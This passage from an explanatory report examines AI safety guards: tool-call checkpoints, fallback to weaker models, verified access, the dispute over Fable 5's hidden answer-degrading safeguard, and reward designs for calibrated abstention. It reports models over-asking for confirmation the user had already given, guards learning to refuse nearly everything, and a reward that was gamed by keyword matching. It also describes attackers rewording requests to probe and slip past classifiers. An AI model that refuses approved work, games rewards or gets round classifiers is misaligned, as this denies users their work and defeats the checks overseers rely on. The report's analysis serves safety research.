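The test used 144 simulated tasks in human resources and server administration. In 120, something was missing and the agent should have paused. In the other 24, the user had approved the action. Seven models worked under three conditions. In the first, they had no safety policy and were told to be efficient and not delay. In the second, they were prompted to avoid guessing and to confirm sensitive operations. The third added checkpoints, software checks that run before each tool call and that the agent can't override. A separate GPT-4o judged whether the user had given approval. It read the conversation but not the agent's reasoning,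 which makes it harder for one malicious instruction to fool both models.

Each cell gives the share of hazardous tasks blocked, then the share of approved tasks completed.

| Model | No policy | Policy in the prompt | Checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% / 79% | 83% / 4% | 90% / 92% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 68% / 71% | 78% / 79% | 90% / 83% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% / 92% | 63% / 83% | 88% / 75% |
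| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69% / 25% | 76% / 4% | 91% / 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% / 29% | 76% / 8% | 90% / 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% / 46% | 82% / 63% | 91% / 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74% / 54% | 78% / 67% | 88% / 83% |

With the policy in the prompt, GPT-4o completed one of the 24 approved tasks, because it kept asking for confirmation that the user had already given. With checkpoints, it completed 22. But the checkpoint condition also added a line to the prompt telling the agent not to ask again after approval. Some of the improvement may come from that line, which the study did not test on its own.

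The completion rates are also uncertain because there were so few approved tasks. Even if the 24 approved tasks were independent, 22 successes would fit a true rate anywhere from about 73% to 99%. They are not independent, because the researchers wrote 24 original scenarios and had a language model paraphrase each five times, which suggests the approved tasks came from about four originals. The blocking rates may understate safety, because Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian attribute the remaining 9% to 12% of hazardous tasks to agents that stopped on their own before calling a tool.

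The check on the current state polls up to five times at half-second intervals, so it can take a few seconds. Approval takes as long as the user needs to respond. Checkpoints protect users from an agent's guesses and from some hidden instructions, but they do little against a malicious user, who can supply every detail and approve every step.

### Fallback to a weaker model

Anthropic's Fable models send many flagged requests to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* describes the process for Fable 5 and 5.1:

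1. Classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and memory. Text that the user did not write can therefore trigger a switch.
2. If a classifier flags the request, the system reruns it on an Opus model in the same conversation. Biology and chemistry requests go to Opus 5, and offensive cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8.
3. The user sees a notice, and a label on the answer names the model that wrote it.
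4. The conversation stays on the Opus model until the user switches back. If the flagged request is still in the conversation, it may trigger another switch.

Users can turn this fallback off, in which case a flagged request pauses the conversation. Developers who use Anthropic's API have to set it up themselves. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes the same kind of routing for the newer model.

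Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that the arrangement differs by model and topic. Opus 5 falls back to Opus 4.8 for requests about penetration testing and writing exploits, but not for biology, where Anthropic considers it less capable of dangerous research than Fable 5. The more capable Opus 5.5 also falls back for requests about dual-use biology. Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 both block attempts to extract their internal reasoning, with no fallback.

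At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic argued that an answer from Opus 4.8 is a far better experience than a refusal. If a false flag does less harm, flagging more requests is justified, provided the weaker model gives attackers little help. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* gives a rough idea of what honest users lose. On the Agents' Last Exam benchmark, the pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 handled itself and 17.6% on tasks where its safeguards diverted responses to Opus 4.8. The two groups contain different tasks, so the gap may partly reflect differences in difficulty.

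Fallback limits an attacker to the help that the weaker model can and will provide. That limit rises as models improve. Fable 5's biology requests went to Opus 4.8 at launch and now go to the stronger Opus 5. The fallback model also has its own safeguards, so it may block the request again.

An attacker can learn from the notice which wordings the classifiers catch. To make large-scale probing more expensive, Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before any output, including those flagged for biology. It says these categories have the fewest false positives, but honest users whose requests are blocked in them are also charged.

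### Verified access

Verification programmes, such as the one for security professionals described earlier, check a person or organisation once instead of judging the same claim in every conversation. Anthropic offers the same model to everyone as Fable 5.1 and, with looser safeguards, to vetted users as Mythos 5.1. Its Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals access to Mythos 5.1's biology capabilities while keeping the other safeguards in place.

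Vetting lowers the base rate of attackers. Suppose 5% of the people who ask for help with penetration testing are attackers, and that vetting admits 95% of the honest applicants but only 1% of the attackers. Among admitted users, the odds of an attack are (5 × 0.01) to (95 × 0.95), or about 0.06%. In the earlier example, where a miss was 100 times as bad as a false block, the guard allowed any request with less than a 0.2% chance of being an attack. It would therefore allow a prompt from a vetted user that would need a second look if a stranger sent it.

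Vetting makes honest users apply and wait, and some can't apply at all. Mythos 5.1 was initially available only to a set of US organisations, which left out independent researchers and most of the world. Vetting also only partly solves the dual-use problem, since a vetted user can misuse the model or leak its output, and a stolen vetted account is more useful to an attacker than an ordinary one.

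### The dispute over hidden safeguards

When Fable 5 launched on 9 June 2026, one of its safeguards operated without giving notice. The programmer Willison (2026) quoted the description of it from the model's system card, the document that reports its safety tests. Fable 5 would still answer requests aimed at developing frontier language models, such as building the infrastructure to train them, but the safeguard would make the answers less effective. It could do this by changing the prompt, fine-tuning a small part of the model, or using steering vectors, which shift a model's behaviour by altering its internal activations. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. It argued that recent models could speed up their own development, and that the safeguard would avoid helping those most willing to break its terms of service.

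Researchers objected within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported complaints about the secrecy and the restriction itself. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it appalling to lose access "in an under the table fashion". Jeremy Howard of the research group fast.ai objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier AI research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety had been hype to justify monopolistic behaviour.

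Anthropic reversed the policy by the next day and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". It explained, in a statement Willison also quoted, that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, and making it robust takes time. A hidden safeguard can target requests more narrowly, which had let Anthropic release the model quickly with very few false positives.

An attacker who sees each block can probe the classifier by rewording the request until one version passes, so a classifier whose blocks are visible has to block more of the harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Hiding the blocks removes that signal, although a determined attacker could still look for them by comparing the answers with another model's.

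A false positive does more damage when the user can't see it. Users who see a block can rephrase the request, use another model or report the mistake, but those who unknowingly get a weakened answer may build on it. Outsiders can't check how often this happens because the people affected don't know there is anything to report. A low false positive rate alone therefore doesn't show that a hidden safeguard harms honest users less than a visible one.

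When a request about developing frontier models is flagged, the system now switches to an Opus model and tells the user. Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. The notice addressed the complaint about secrecy but not the one about the restriction itself. Willison welcomed the notice but wanted Anthropic to stop restricting this category of requests altogether. Anthropic has since extended the restriction to Opus 5.5.

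## Rewards and losses that count both errors and ambiguity

A system can defer a doubtful request, ask about it or fall back to a weaker model only if its guard identifies the request as doubtful. Common training methods discourage this. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) compares the problem to an exam in which a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer or a blank earns nothing. Students who don't know the answer should guess, because guessing can only help their score. The same reward encourages a guard to guess. If a prompt is equally likely to be harmful or benign, either label earns half a point on average, while abstaining earns nothing.

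### A penalty for wrong answers

The paper proposes giving 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, where t is the confidence the examiner requires. An answer with probability c of being correct then earns, on average:

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero exactly when c is greater than t. A penalty of 1 makes answering worthwhile above 50% confidence, a penalty of 3 above 75% and a penalty of 9 above 90%. (The paper lists a penalty of 2 for 75%, but its own formula gives 3.)

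A guard with two labels can always pick one that is at least 50% likely to be right, so abstaining can raise its expected reward only if the penalty for a wrong label is above 1. With a penalty of 9, it should pass prompts with less than a 10% probability of harm, flag those above 90% and abstain in between. An operator who considers misses worse than false blocks can use the losses from Chow's rule as negative rewards. A reward of −100 for a miss, −1 for a false block and −0.2 for abstaining gives the thresholds of 0.002 and 0.8 from the earlier example.

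Stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the prompt is not enough to make models abstain when they should. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) tested 11 frontier models on questions in maths, medicine and science. The prompt stated the penalty, allowed abstention and asked for the highest expected score. As the penalty rose from 1 to 100, the models still almost never abstained, and they soon scored worse than a program that always abstained. More capable models are not necessarily better at abstaining. *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that reasoning models were more accurate but worse at abstaining, and *Abstain-R1* (2026) found that abstention did not improve steadily with model size. Reliable abstention therefore seems to need its own training reward.

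### Rewards for calibrated confidence

A fixed penalty trains the guard for one confidence threshold. An operator whose priorities change would have to retrain it. If the guard instead learns to report accurate probabilities, the operator can choose the thresholds later.

Under a proper scoring rule, stating the true probability gets the best average score. One example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0). The table compares the Brier score with the unsquared difference for a prompt that has a 70% chance of being harmful. Lower scores are better.

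| Stated probability of harm | Average Brier score | Average plain difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

When the true probability is 0.7, a classifier gets its best expected Brier score by reporting 0.7, whereas scoring by the plain difference rewards it for reporting 1. Log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, is also proper, meaning that reporting the true probability gives the best expected score. Guards that learn label words from examples usually minimise log loss, so their overconfidence must come from something other than the loss, such as overfitting or unfamiliar inputs.

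A reward of 1 for a correct label and 0 otherwise is not a proper scoring rule, and *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) predicts that it will produce overconfident models. The paper also notes that developers who have the correct labels can train directly on a scoring rule, which reaches the same optimum as reinforcement learning without the noise from sampling answers. Reinforcement learning is more useful for guards that write out their reasoning, because there is no single correct version of the reasoning to imitate.

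Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to give an answer and a confidence q, using this reward:

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. An answer with probability p of being right earns the most on average, p², when the model states q = p. For the prompt with a 70% chance of harm, the average reward is 0.49 for "unsafe" at 70% confidence, 0.40 for "unsafe" at 100% and 0.09 for "safe" at 30%. The model therefore does best by choosing the more likely label and stating its confidence accurately.

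Replacing the Brier term with log loss can make a deliberately wrong answer score higher than an honest one. A model that gives an answer certain to be wrong and states 0% confidence earns zero, while an honest answer at 50% confidence earns about −0.19 on average. This can't happen with only two labels, since one of them is always at least 50% likely to be right. But a guard that also names the type of harm could avoid the negative score by naming an absurd category with 0% confidence.

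Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require combining several documents. Rewarding correctness alone gave 63.0% accuracy and an ECE of 37%, while the combined reward gave 62.1% accuracy and an ECE of 3%. On other datasets, the ECE was 40% before training, 46% after training with the correctness reward, and 21% after training with the combined reward, so the correctness reward made calibration worse. Even 21% is too high for an operator to treat the stated confidence as a probability. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the combined reward by also using the confidence expressed in the model's reasoning.

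A separate classifier that judged the answers of the model trained with the correctness reward had an ECE of 7% on the original task and 24% elsewhere. An operator who can't retrain a guard could therefore get much of the benefit by adding a second model, but would have to run both.

### Weighting misses more heavily

A developer can also make one error count more during training. Suppose the loss on each harmful example is multiplied by k:

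- harmful example: loss = −k × log(s)
- benign example: loss = −log(1 − s)

Here s is the guard's score. If a share p of similar inputs is harmful, the score with the lowest average loss is:

s = kp / (kp + 1 − p)

With a weight of k = 10, a true harm probability of 0.1 gives a score of 1/1.9, or about 0.53. The weight multiplies the odds of harm by ten, so the score is no longer the probability of harm.

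This matters when the operator sets a threshold. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false block, the guard should block requests with a probability of harm above 1/11, or about 0.091. A true probability of 1/11 gives a weighted score of exactly 0.5, so a threshold of 0.5 already reflects the ten-to-one weighting. Using 0.091 on the weighted scores applies that weighting twice.

| True probability of harm | Weighted score | Decision at 0.5 | Decision at 0.091 |
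|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.05 | Allow | Allow |
| 0.02 | 0.17 | Allow | Block |
| 0.05 | 0.34 | Allow | Block |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | Block | Block |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | Block | Block |

Counting the costs twice, once in the training loss and again in the threshold, blocks everything with more than about a 1% chance of harm, as if a miss were 100 times as bad as a false block rather than 10 times. To count them once, the operator should either keep the threshold at 0.5 or divide the classifier's odds by ten and then use a threshold of 0.091.

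Repeating each harmful example ten times in the training data has the same effect as the weight. *TWGuard* (2026), a study of guards for local language use, compared training sets with different shares of harmful content. The guard trained on the natural, mostly safe mix wrongly flagged 0.2% of benign inputs. With equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples, the rate was 0.9% or 1.7%, depending on whether the developers added artificial variations of the examples. The shift in scores described above may explain part of the gap, and a higher threshold could undo that shift.

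If a guard's probabilities are accurate, changing the threshold has the same effect as weighting and needs no retraining. Weighting is more useful when a guard returns only a verdict, or when harmful examples are so rare that they have little effect on ordinary training.

### Guard models trained by reinforcement learning

Several guards were trained with rewards that score a miss and a false flag the same. *ProGuard* (2025) and *GSPR* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) give 1 for a correct safety label and 0 for a wrong one. Neither reward has a separate option for abstaining. *GuardReasoner-VL* (2025) and *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) also adjust the reward for the length of the guard's reasoning. *GuardReasoner-Omni* penalises long reasoning only when every label is right, so the guard can reason longer without penalty on cases it gets wrong.

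Rewards that look neutral can still favour one kind of error. GSPR also gives a reward for naming the right category of harm. The category for safe content is always "not applicable", so a correct "safe" verdict earns the full reward, while a correct "unsafe" verdict does so only if the category is also right. If the two parts have equal weight and the guard names the right category 60% of the time, a correct flag earns 0.8 of the full reward on average. Flagging then has the higher expected reward only when the probability of harm is above 1/1.8, or about 56%. ProGuard's category bonus favours flagging instead, because only harmful content can earn it.

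*MedGuardBench* (Khosravi, Wen and colleagues, 2026) explicitly penalizes both kinds of error. Its guards judge whether a prescription is safe for a particular patient, based on details such as allergies, kidney function and other medicines. Each guard learned first from worked examples and then through reinforcement learning. In an early run, the guards missed more unsafe prescriptions and flagged risks indiscriminately, so the researchers added a penalty of 1.0 for each miss and 0.3 for each false risk flag.

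By the paper's formula, a guard that misses a prescription with one risk scores about 3.4 points lower than it would for a correct answer. If it flags a safe prescription for one false risk, it scores about 2.3 points lower. A miss is therefore about 1.5 times as bad as a false flag. The ratio between the penalties alone is more than three, but the guard also loses the points it would have earned for being right.

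The same reward lowered the false positive rate in five of the 12 models tested and raised it in the other seven. Each cell below gives the share of unsafe prescriptions caught, then the share of safe ones wrongly flagged.

| Model | Worked examples only | Then reinforcement learning | Then written checks instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 98.4% / 24.6% | 95.5% / 12.9% | 97.1% / 17.1% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 96.3% / 17.4% | 97.6% / 13.1% | 95.8% / 8.9% |
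| WildGuard | 87.1% / 3.7% | 98.8% / 12.8% | 95.8% / 14.6% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 96.3% / 16.9% | 98.4% / 28.3% | 96.6% / 10.9% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 95.3% / 15.4% | 98.4% / 40.1% | 96.6% / 16.9% |

The method in the last column adds no new reward, but trains the guard to write down the evidence for each risk before deciding whether to flag it. This lowered the false positive rate in nine of the 12 models. False alarms remained about as common as before when the guard instead received an extra round of ordinary training or had the evidence check supplied in its prompt. For this task, training the guard to examine the evidence reduced over-blocking more reliably than reinforcement learning did.

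These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the two penalties. The reinforcement learning stage also added hard cases and rewards for naming risks, so any of these could have caused the changes.

### Two uses of an ambiguity weight

A reward that distinguishes misses from false blocks still treats every label as equally certain. A developer can give each training example an ambiguity weight, w, from 0 (clear label) to 1 (highly unclear label). The term "ambiguity-weighted reward" describes such designs in general and is not the name of one established method. The weight can serve two different purposes.

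**Discounting errors.** The developer multiplies the loss on each example by 1 − w, so an error counts a tenth as much when w = 0.9. This limits the damage from unreliable labels, but it doesn't train the guard to abstain. It can also distort the scores. Suppose half of a group of similar prompts are harmful, and annotators give the harmful ones w = 0.5 and the benign ones w = 0. The score that minimizes the loss for the group falls from 0.50 to 0.33.

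Harmful prompts disguised as fiction often look ambiguous, as in the study by Ferrao and colleagues. A more serious risk is that discounting errors on these prompts would weaken training on the attacks that are most important for a guard to learn.

**Rewarding abstention.** The developer can instead reward abstaining on unclear examples and penalise it on clear ones. As an illustration, suppose a correct verdict earns 1, a wrong one earns −1 and abstaining earns:

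0.5w − (1 − w)

A verdict with confidence c earns 2c − 1 on average. At w = 0.9, abstaining earns 0.35 and a verdict with 60% confidence earns 0.2, so the guard should abstain. At w = 0.2, abstaining earns −0.7 and a verdict with 95% confidence earns 0.9, so the guard should give a verdict. In general, abstaining is better when c is below 0.75w. With two labels, c is never below 0.5, so abstaining can be better only if w is above two thirds.

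The same reward can penalize misses and false blocks differently. If a miss earns −10 and a false block still earns −1, the best decisions are as follows.

| Ambiguity weight | Reward for abstaining | Allow if the probability of harm is below | Block if it is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.059 | 0.675 |
| 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.086 | 0.525 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.114 | 0.375 |
| 0.2 | −0.70 | 0.154 | 0.154 |

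At w = 0.2 the band disappears, and the guard should always decide.

An ambiguity weight is unnecessary when the labels reflect how often similar prompts are harmful. A calibrated guard will already have low confidence on ambiguous prompts and will abstain on them under Chow's rule, so adding a weight would count the same uncertainty twice. The weight helps when the labels omit that uncertainty. For example, if 60% of annotators call each prompt in a group unsafe, a majority vote labels every one unsafe. A guard can learn to match those labels perfectly, and a reward for correct verdicts will not reflect the 40% of annotators who disagreed.

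Another option is to use 0.6 as the training label instead of 1. The score that minimizes log loss is then 0.6, which preserves the disagreement. But that score estimates the share of annotators who would flag the prompt, not how likely the prompt is to cause harm.

### HumblePRM: rewarding each step of the judgment

In *HumblePRM*, Reddy, Yang and Zhai (November 2026) tested a reward for abstaining on ambiguous inputs, using right-or-wrong labels for each reasoning step instead of a sliding weight. They trained assistants that answer questions about images, not guards. When these assistants abstain because an image is unclear, the user gets a refusal rather than a second opinion.

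Suppose a photo shows unmarked capsules that could be vitamins or illegal drugs. A model might correctly describe them as unmarked and still treat them as vitamins. A reward for the final answer can't distinguish this mistake from misreading the photo. HumblePRM is a process reward model, meaning that it scores each step of an answer separately:

1. **Perception.** Does the description match the image?
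2. **Calibration.** Does the description justify the model's confidence?
3. **Response.** Is the final reply appropriate?

Language models wrote 3,000 example answers, half of them about ambiguous images. Half of all the answers were correct throughout. A quarter misdescribed the image but reasoned correctly from that description, so their calibration step still counted as correct. The last quarter described the image correctly but drew an overconfident conclusion.

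A small model learned to score the steps from these examples. Reddy and colleagues used its scores as the reward for two assistants, Qwen 3.5 2B and Gemma 4 E4B. For comparison, they trained a second reward model on the same examples but gave it only the label for the final response.

The tests used 1,200 questions about clear images and 931 image-question pairs that three frontier models had all judged ambiguous. GPT-5.4 scored the answers twice, first with two labels and then with three. The two labels were abstaining because of the ambiguity and treating the situation as clear. The three labels were helping, abstaining, and failing to answer for another reason.

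| Assistant and reward | Correct on clear images | Abstains on ambiguous images, two labels | Abstains on ambiguous images, three labels | Abstains on clear safe images, three labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, original | 47.4% | 48.7% | 21.8% | 0.26% |
| Qwen, final response only | 54.7% | 48.3% | 72.5% | 11.7% |
| Qwen, HumblePRM | 54.1% | 61.6% | 91.1% | 4.84% |
| Gemma, original | 60.1% | 59.0% | 12.1% | 0.17% |
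| Gemma, final response only | 62.6% | 55.4% | 28.5% | 1.25% |
| Gemma, HumblePRM | 63.2% | 63.6% | 38.8% | 1.76% |

On Qwen, HumblePRM raised abstention on ambiguous images from 21.8% to 91.1%, with 4.84% over-abstention on clear, safe images. It did better on both measures than the final-response reward. On Gemma, abstention on ambiguous images rose less, from 12.1% to 38.8%, and over-abstention was slightly higher than with the final-response reward.

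The size of the effect depends heavily on the scoring. With two labels instead of three, HumblePRM's gain over the original model was only 13 points on Qwen and 5 on Gemma. The three-label rates for abstaining and helping add up to 100%, so they apparently leave out answers given the third label. Leaving those answers out could only raise the abstention rate, yet the original Qwen model's rate was much lower with three labels, so GPT-5.4 must have judged some of the same answers differently under the two sets of instructions. No people checked the judgments or the ambiguity labels, and the study didn't repeat training to measure random variation.

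A small over-abstention rate can still affect many users. If 1,000 of 100,000 images were ambiguous and the rest were clear and safe, the HumblePRM version of Qwen would abstain on about 911 ambiguous images and 4,790 clear ones. The original model would abstain on about 218 ambiguous images and 257 clear ones.

The results may not carry over to the hardest cases for text guards. Reddy and colleagues excluded ambiguity that depends on the user's intent, credentials or permission, and guards often lack this information. Their method would need new training examples in which the missing information is about the user rather than the image.

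### Boundary Guidance: keeping answers away from the threshold

Training can also change the text that a guard has to judge. Developers sometimes train a main model to avoid its guard's blocks. Ball and Haupt (2026), in *Don't Walk the Line*, argue that this can push answers just under the threshold, where guards make many mistakes. Their method, Boundary Guidance, rewards the main model for answers that the guard can classify confidently:

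reward = helpfulness + |guard's score − 0.5|

The second term is zero at the threshold and rises to 0.5 as the score approaches 0 or 1. So even a clearly harmful answer can earn a reward, because the guard should block it.

Ball and Haupt show that this makes sense under certain assumptions. Suppose that as the score rises, blocking becomes more worthwhile and allowing less so, and that the two are equally good at the threshold. The system's expected benefit is then lowest at the threshold and never falls as the score moves away from it. The result depends on higher scores meaning more harm.

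They trained each of four models twice with Llama Guard 2 as the guard, once with the full reward and once with only the guard's term. GPT-4.1 judged the output of the whole system, counting each blocked answer as harmless but unhelpful. The table gives the average scores for the original model, the full reward and the guard-only reward.

| Main model | Helpfulness: original / full / guard-only | Harmfulness: original / full / guard-only |
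|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 2.13 / 2.26 / 1.40 | 0.27 / 0.17 / 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.72 / 2.75 / 2.75 | 0.19 / 0.04 / 0.03 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.63 / 2.66 / 2.67 | 0.07 / 0.04 / 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.77 / 2.71 / 2.80 | 0.14 / 0.03 / 0.05 |

The full reward reduced harmfulness in all four models. Helpfulness rose significantly in two and didn't change significantly in the other two. The abstract of the conference version of *Don't Walk the Line* accordingly describes usefulness as maintained or improved.

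The exception was the smallest model, which learned to refuse almost everything when trained with the guard-only reward. Refusals are far from the threshold, so they receive a high reward even when they are unhelpful. Weaker guards also caused problems. With ShieldGemma-2B and the guard-only reward, Qwen2.5-7B's helpfulness fell from 2.99 to 2.10.

In another variant, the reward encouraged clearly harmful answers to harmful prompts, so that the guard could catch them more easily. Harmfulness rose in three of the four models, and helpfulness fell in all four. The main models refused less often, and the guard didn't catch all of the extra harmful answers.

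The main comparisons are with the original models, so they don't show how much better Boundary Guidance is than training a model only to avoid blocks, the practice the paper criticises. Each result also comes from a single training run. The main model may learn to write harmful answers that the guard confidently classifies as safe. Fewer answers would then fall in the range where the guard abstains, but the errors outside it would be harder to find. An operator who trains a model this way should measure the guard's calibration again on the trained model's answers.

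### How these rewards fail

Many training sets are half harmful, which makes flagging everything look better than it would on live traffic. Suppose the penalty is 10 for a miss and 1 for a false flag. On such a set, a classifier that flags everything has an average loss of 0.5 per item, while one that misses 10% of harmful items and flags 1% of benign ones has a loss of 0.505. If only 0.1% of live traffic is harmful, the first classifier's loss rises to 0.999 per request and the second's falls to about 0.011. A developer who bases the penalties on the real-world harm of each error must therefore also correct for the share of harmful items in the training data.

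In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) found a related effect in models that check programs for bugs. The models earned a reward for approving any program, or for reporting a bug with an input that made the program fail. When the average reward for trying to report a bug in a faulty program was twice the reward for approving it, two models still approved 79% and 78% of the sound programs, about as many as before training. When it was three times as large, they approved only 45% and 52%. The larger reward for finding bugs had trained them to report bugs in sound programs. A guard could learn to over-block in the same way if the reward for catching harmful content is too large.

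A guard that always abstains gives no wrong verdicts, so a loss that counts only wrong verdicts doesn't penalize it. *Playing it Safe* (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019) addresses this problem for image classifiers trained to abstain on images that an attacker has altered. It counts abstention as an error on an ordinary image but not on an altered one.

A harsh penalty for wrong answers can have the same result. Bottman and Oblomkov trained a small model on school maths problems, with 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty for a wrong answer. The model was right about 70% of the time when it answered, so answering scored worse on average than abstaining if the penalty was above 2.3. In two runs with a penalty of about 9, the model ended up answering at most 3% of problems. In a run with a penalty of about 3, it kept answering.

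In theory, a penalty of 9 should still let the model answer problems when it is more than 90% sure. But an update on one problem also changes how the model responds to others, so penalties on hard problems can make it stop answering easy ones before it learns to tell the two apart. Bottman and Oblomkov suggest starting with lenient rewards and making them stricter once the model has improved. This worked on logic puzzles, but they did not test it on the maths problems.

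A model can also learn to earn a high reward without doing the task. During GuardAdvisor's training, Huang and colleagues saw a keyword-matching reward approach its maximum within six steps.

Errors in an ambiguity weight matter most when the guard is unsure. In the illustration above, wrongly giving a clear example w = 0.9 does little harm if the guard is 95% confident, because a verdict still earns 0.9 and abstaining earns only 0.35. Marking ambiguous prompts as clear is more damaging. Suppose a group of prompts should all have w = 0.9, but annotators mark some as clear, with w = 0.2. The guard can't see the weights, so it learns from the average reward for abstaining on prompts of that kind. If annotators mark more than about one in seven as clear, a guess with 60% confidence earns more than abstaining, and the reward again favors guessing.

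## How much benign content should be blocked to stop attacks

However a developer trains a guard, someone has to decide how many benign requests to block for each attack it stops. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it chose to block a large number of them and published its reasons over the next two months.

### The safety margin

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that are probably benign but that the company deliberately sets its classifiers to block. Only requests that look very clearly safe get through. In cybersecurity, the margin includes much of the low-risk dual-use category described earlier and some plainly benign work. The margin for Fable 5 was much wider than for any earlier launch.

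Unequal losses already justify blocking some benign requests. In the earlier example without abstention, Chow's rule put the blocking threshold at about a 1% chance of harm. Among requests at that threshold, the guard blocks 100 benign ones for every harmful one.

Anthropic's other reason concerns jailbreaks, many of which are narrow and unlock one specific behaviour. Suppose a change of wording lowers the log-odds of any request's score by 3. A dangerous request that would have scored 0.9 now scores 0.31, and a low-risk request drops from 0.3 to 0.02. A guard that blocks everything above 0.5 now lets the dangerous request through, while one that blocks everything above 0.05 still stops it and lets through only the low-risk request. Anthropic calls a bypass that unlocks only low-risk requests minor. It distinguishes minor bypasses from narrow jailbreaks that reach a harmful behaviour, and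 from universal jailbreaks, which unlock a whole class of harmful behaviours.

The example assumes that more dangerous requests get higher scores, but training a guard on two labels does not guarantee this. It also assumes that the attack lowers the score only moderately. Some of the attacks Biswas tested on prompt-injection detectors scored close to zero, and such an attack would pass at either threshold.

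### The case for a wide margin

Anthropic makes its fullest argument about biology, where Fable 5 launched with almost all queries blocked. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports company tests indicating that the model could give someone developing a biological weapon capabilities they could not find anywhere else. It also cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain active biological and chemical weapons programmes. By this reasoning, even a tiny chance of harm justifies a block when a missed attack could be catastrophic.

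However, blocking prevents only the harm the model would have added, which is very little if another widely available model offers the same help. This argument against blocking is strongest for low-risk security work, because Anthropic's definition of that category includes finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find. It is much weaker for biology if Anthropic's tests are right, though outsiders have to rely on the company, which sells the model, for most of the evidence.

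Anthropic also argues that capable attackers disguise what they want. They can present dangerous work as medical research, because some real medical research involves pathogens and toxins. Making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril was developed from research on toxic components of snake venom. A classifier that passes everything that sounds like medicine will therefore pass some attacks.

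But attackers adapt to a block and try again, while most honest users don't adapt and may give up when an ordinary question trips the classifier. If one in ten attempts at a disguised request gets through, an attacker has an 88% chance of success after 20 independent attempts. A wider margin that lets through only one in 100 cuts this to 18%, but 200 attempts bring it back to 87%. A wider margin therefore stops persistent attackers only if something else limits the number of attempts. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its Mythos-class models, which include Fable 5, for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. It says the aim is to make universal jailbreaks slow and costly enough to catch before anyone uses them at scale.

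Classifiers also make errors, and the margin is meant to absorb some of them. Before launch, outside testers in a bug bounty (a programme that pays people for finding flaws) spent over 1,000 hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. A margin catches harmful requests that score slightly too low, but not those that the classifier confidently scores as benign. It also causes more benign requests to be blocked. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to a weaker model the day after launch, though Fable 5 was answering it normally by the time the article appeared.

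Anthropic also considers falling back to a weaker Claude model tolerable for blocked users. The classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions at launch. That average is a poor measure of the effect on the users blocked most, since a biologist might be blocked all day while a novelist never notices the classifiers. Even after loosening the biology safeguards in August, Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

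Wrongly blocking defenders can also leave other people less safe, because a vulnerability that nobody finds stays unfixed. That harm can be much greater than the blocked user's annoyance. Anthropic endorses the security community's view that defenders gain more than attackers when researchers find and responsibly disclose flaws.

The last premise is that the alternative to a wide margin was a later release. Anthropic says that waiting for a more precise biology classifier would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months. This argument is hard to rebut, because blocked users are roughly where they would have been without the release, and everyone else gains. But it only works until a better classifier is available. It also compares a wide margin with no release, so it doesn't show that the margin had to be as wide as it was.

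The developer alone also decides how many benign blocks one missed attack is worth, and Anthropic has not given a number in any of its posts. Anthropic earns revenue from an early release, while attack victims and blocked researchers have no say in the choice. Outside pressure can change a decision, as it did with the hidden safeguard on AI development. Fortune (2026) noted that the critics of that safeguard included AI safety experts who usually side with the company.

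Most of these disagreements are about the two losses. The table applies Chow's threshold to some made-up values.

| Assumption | Loss from a miss | Loss from a false block | Block above this chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 1 | 1% |
| Misuse could be catastrophic | 10,000 | 1 | 0.01% |
| A weaker model answers instead | 100 | 0.2 | 0.2% |
| Other models offer most of the same help | 5 | 1 | 17% |
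| The blocked user is a defender with urgent work | 100 | 5 | 4.8% |

The highest threshold is more than 1,000 times the lowest, so two people who agree about a classifier's accuracy can still disagree about whether to block nearly every borderline request. A wide margin is easier to defend for biology, where the possible harm is extreme and help may not be available elsewhere, than for routine security work that other models will do.

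### The June and July 2026 episode

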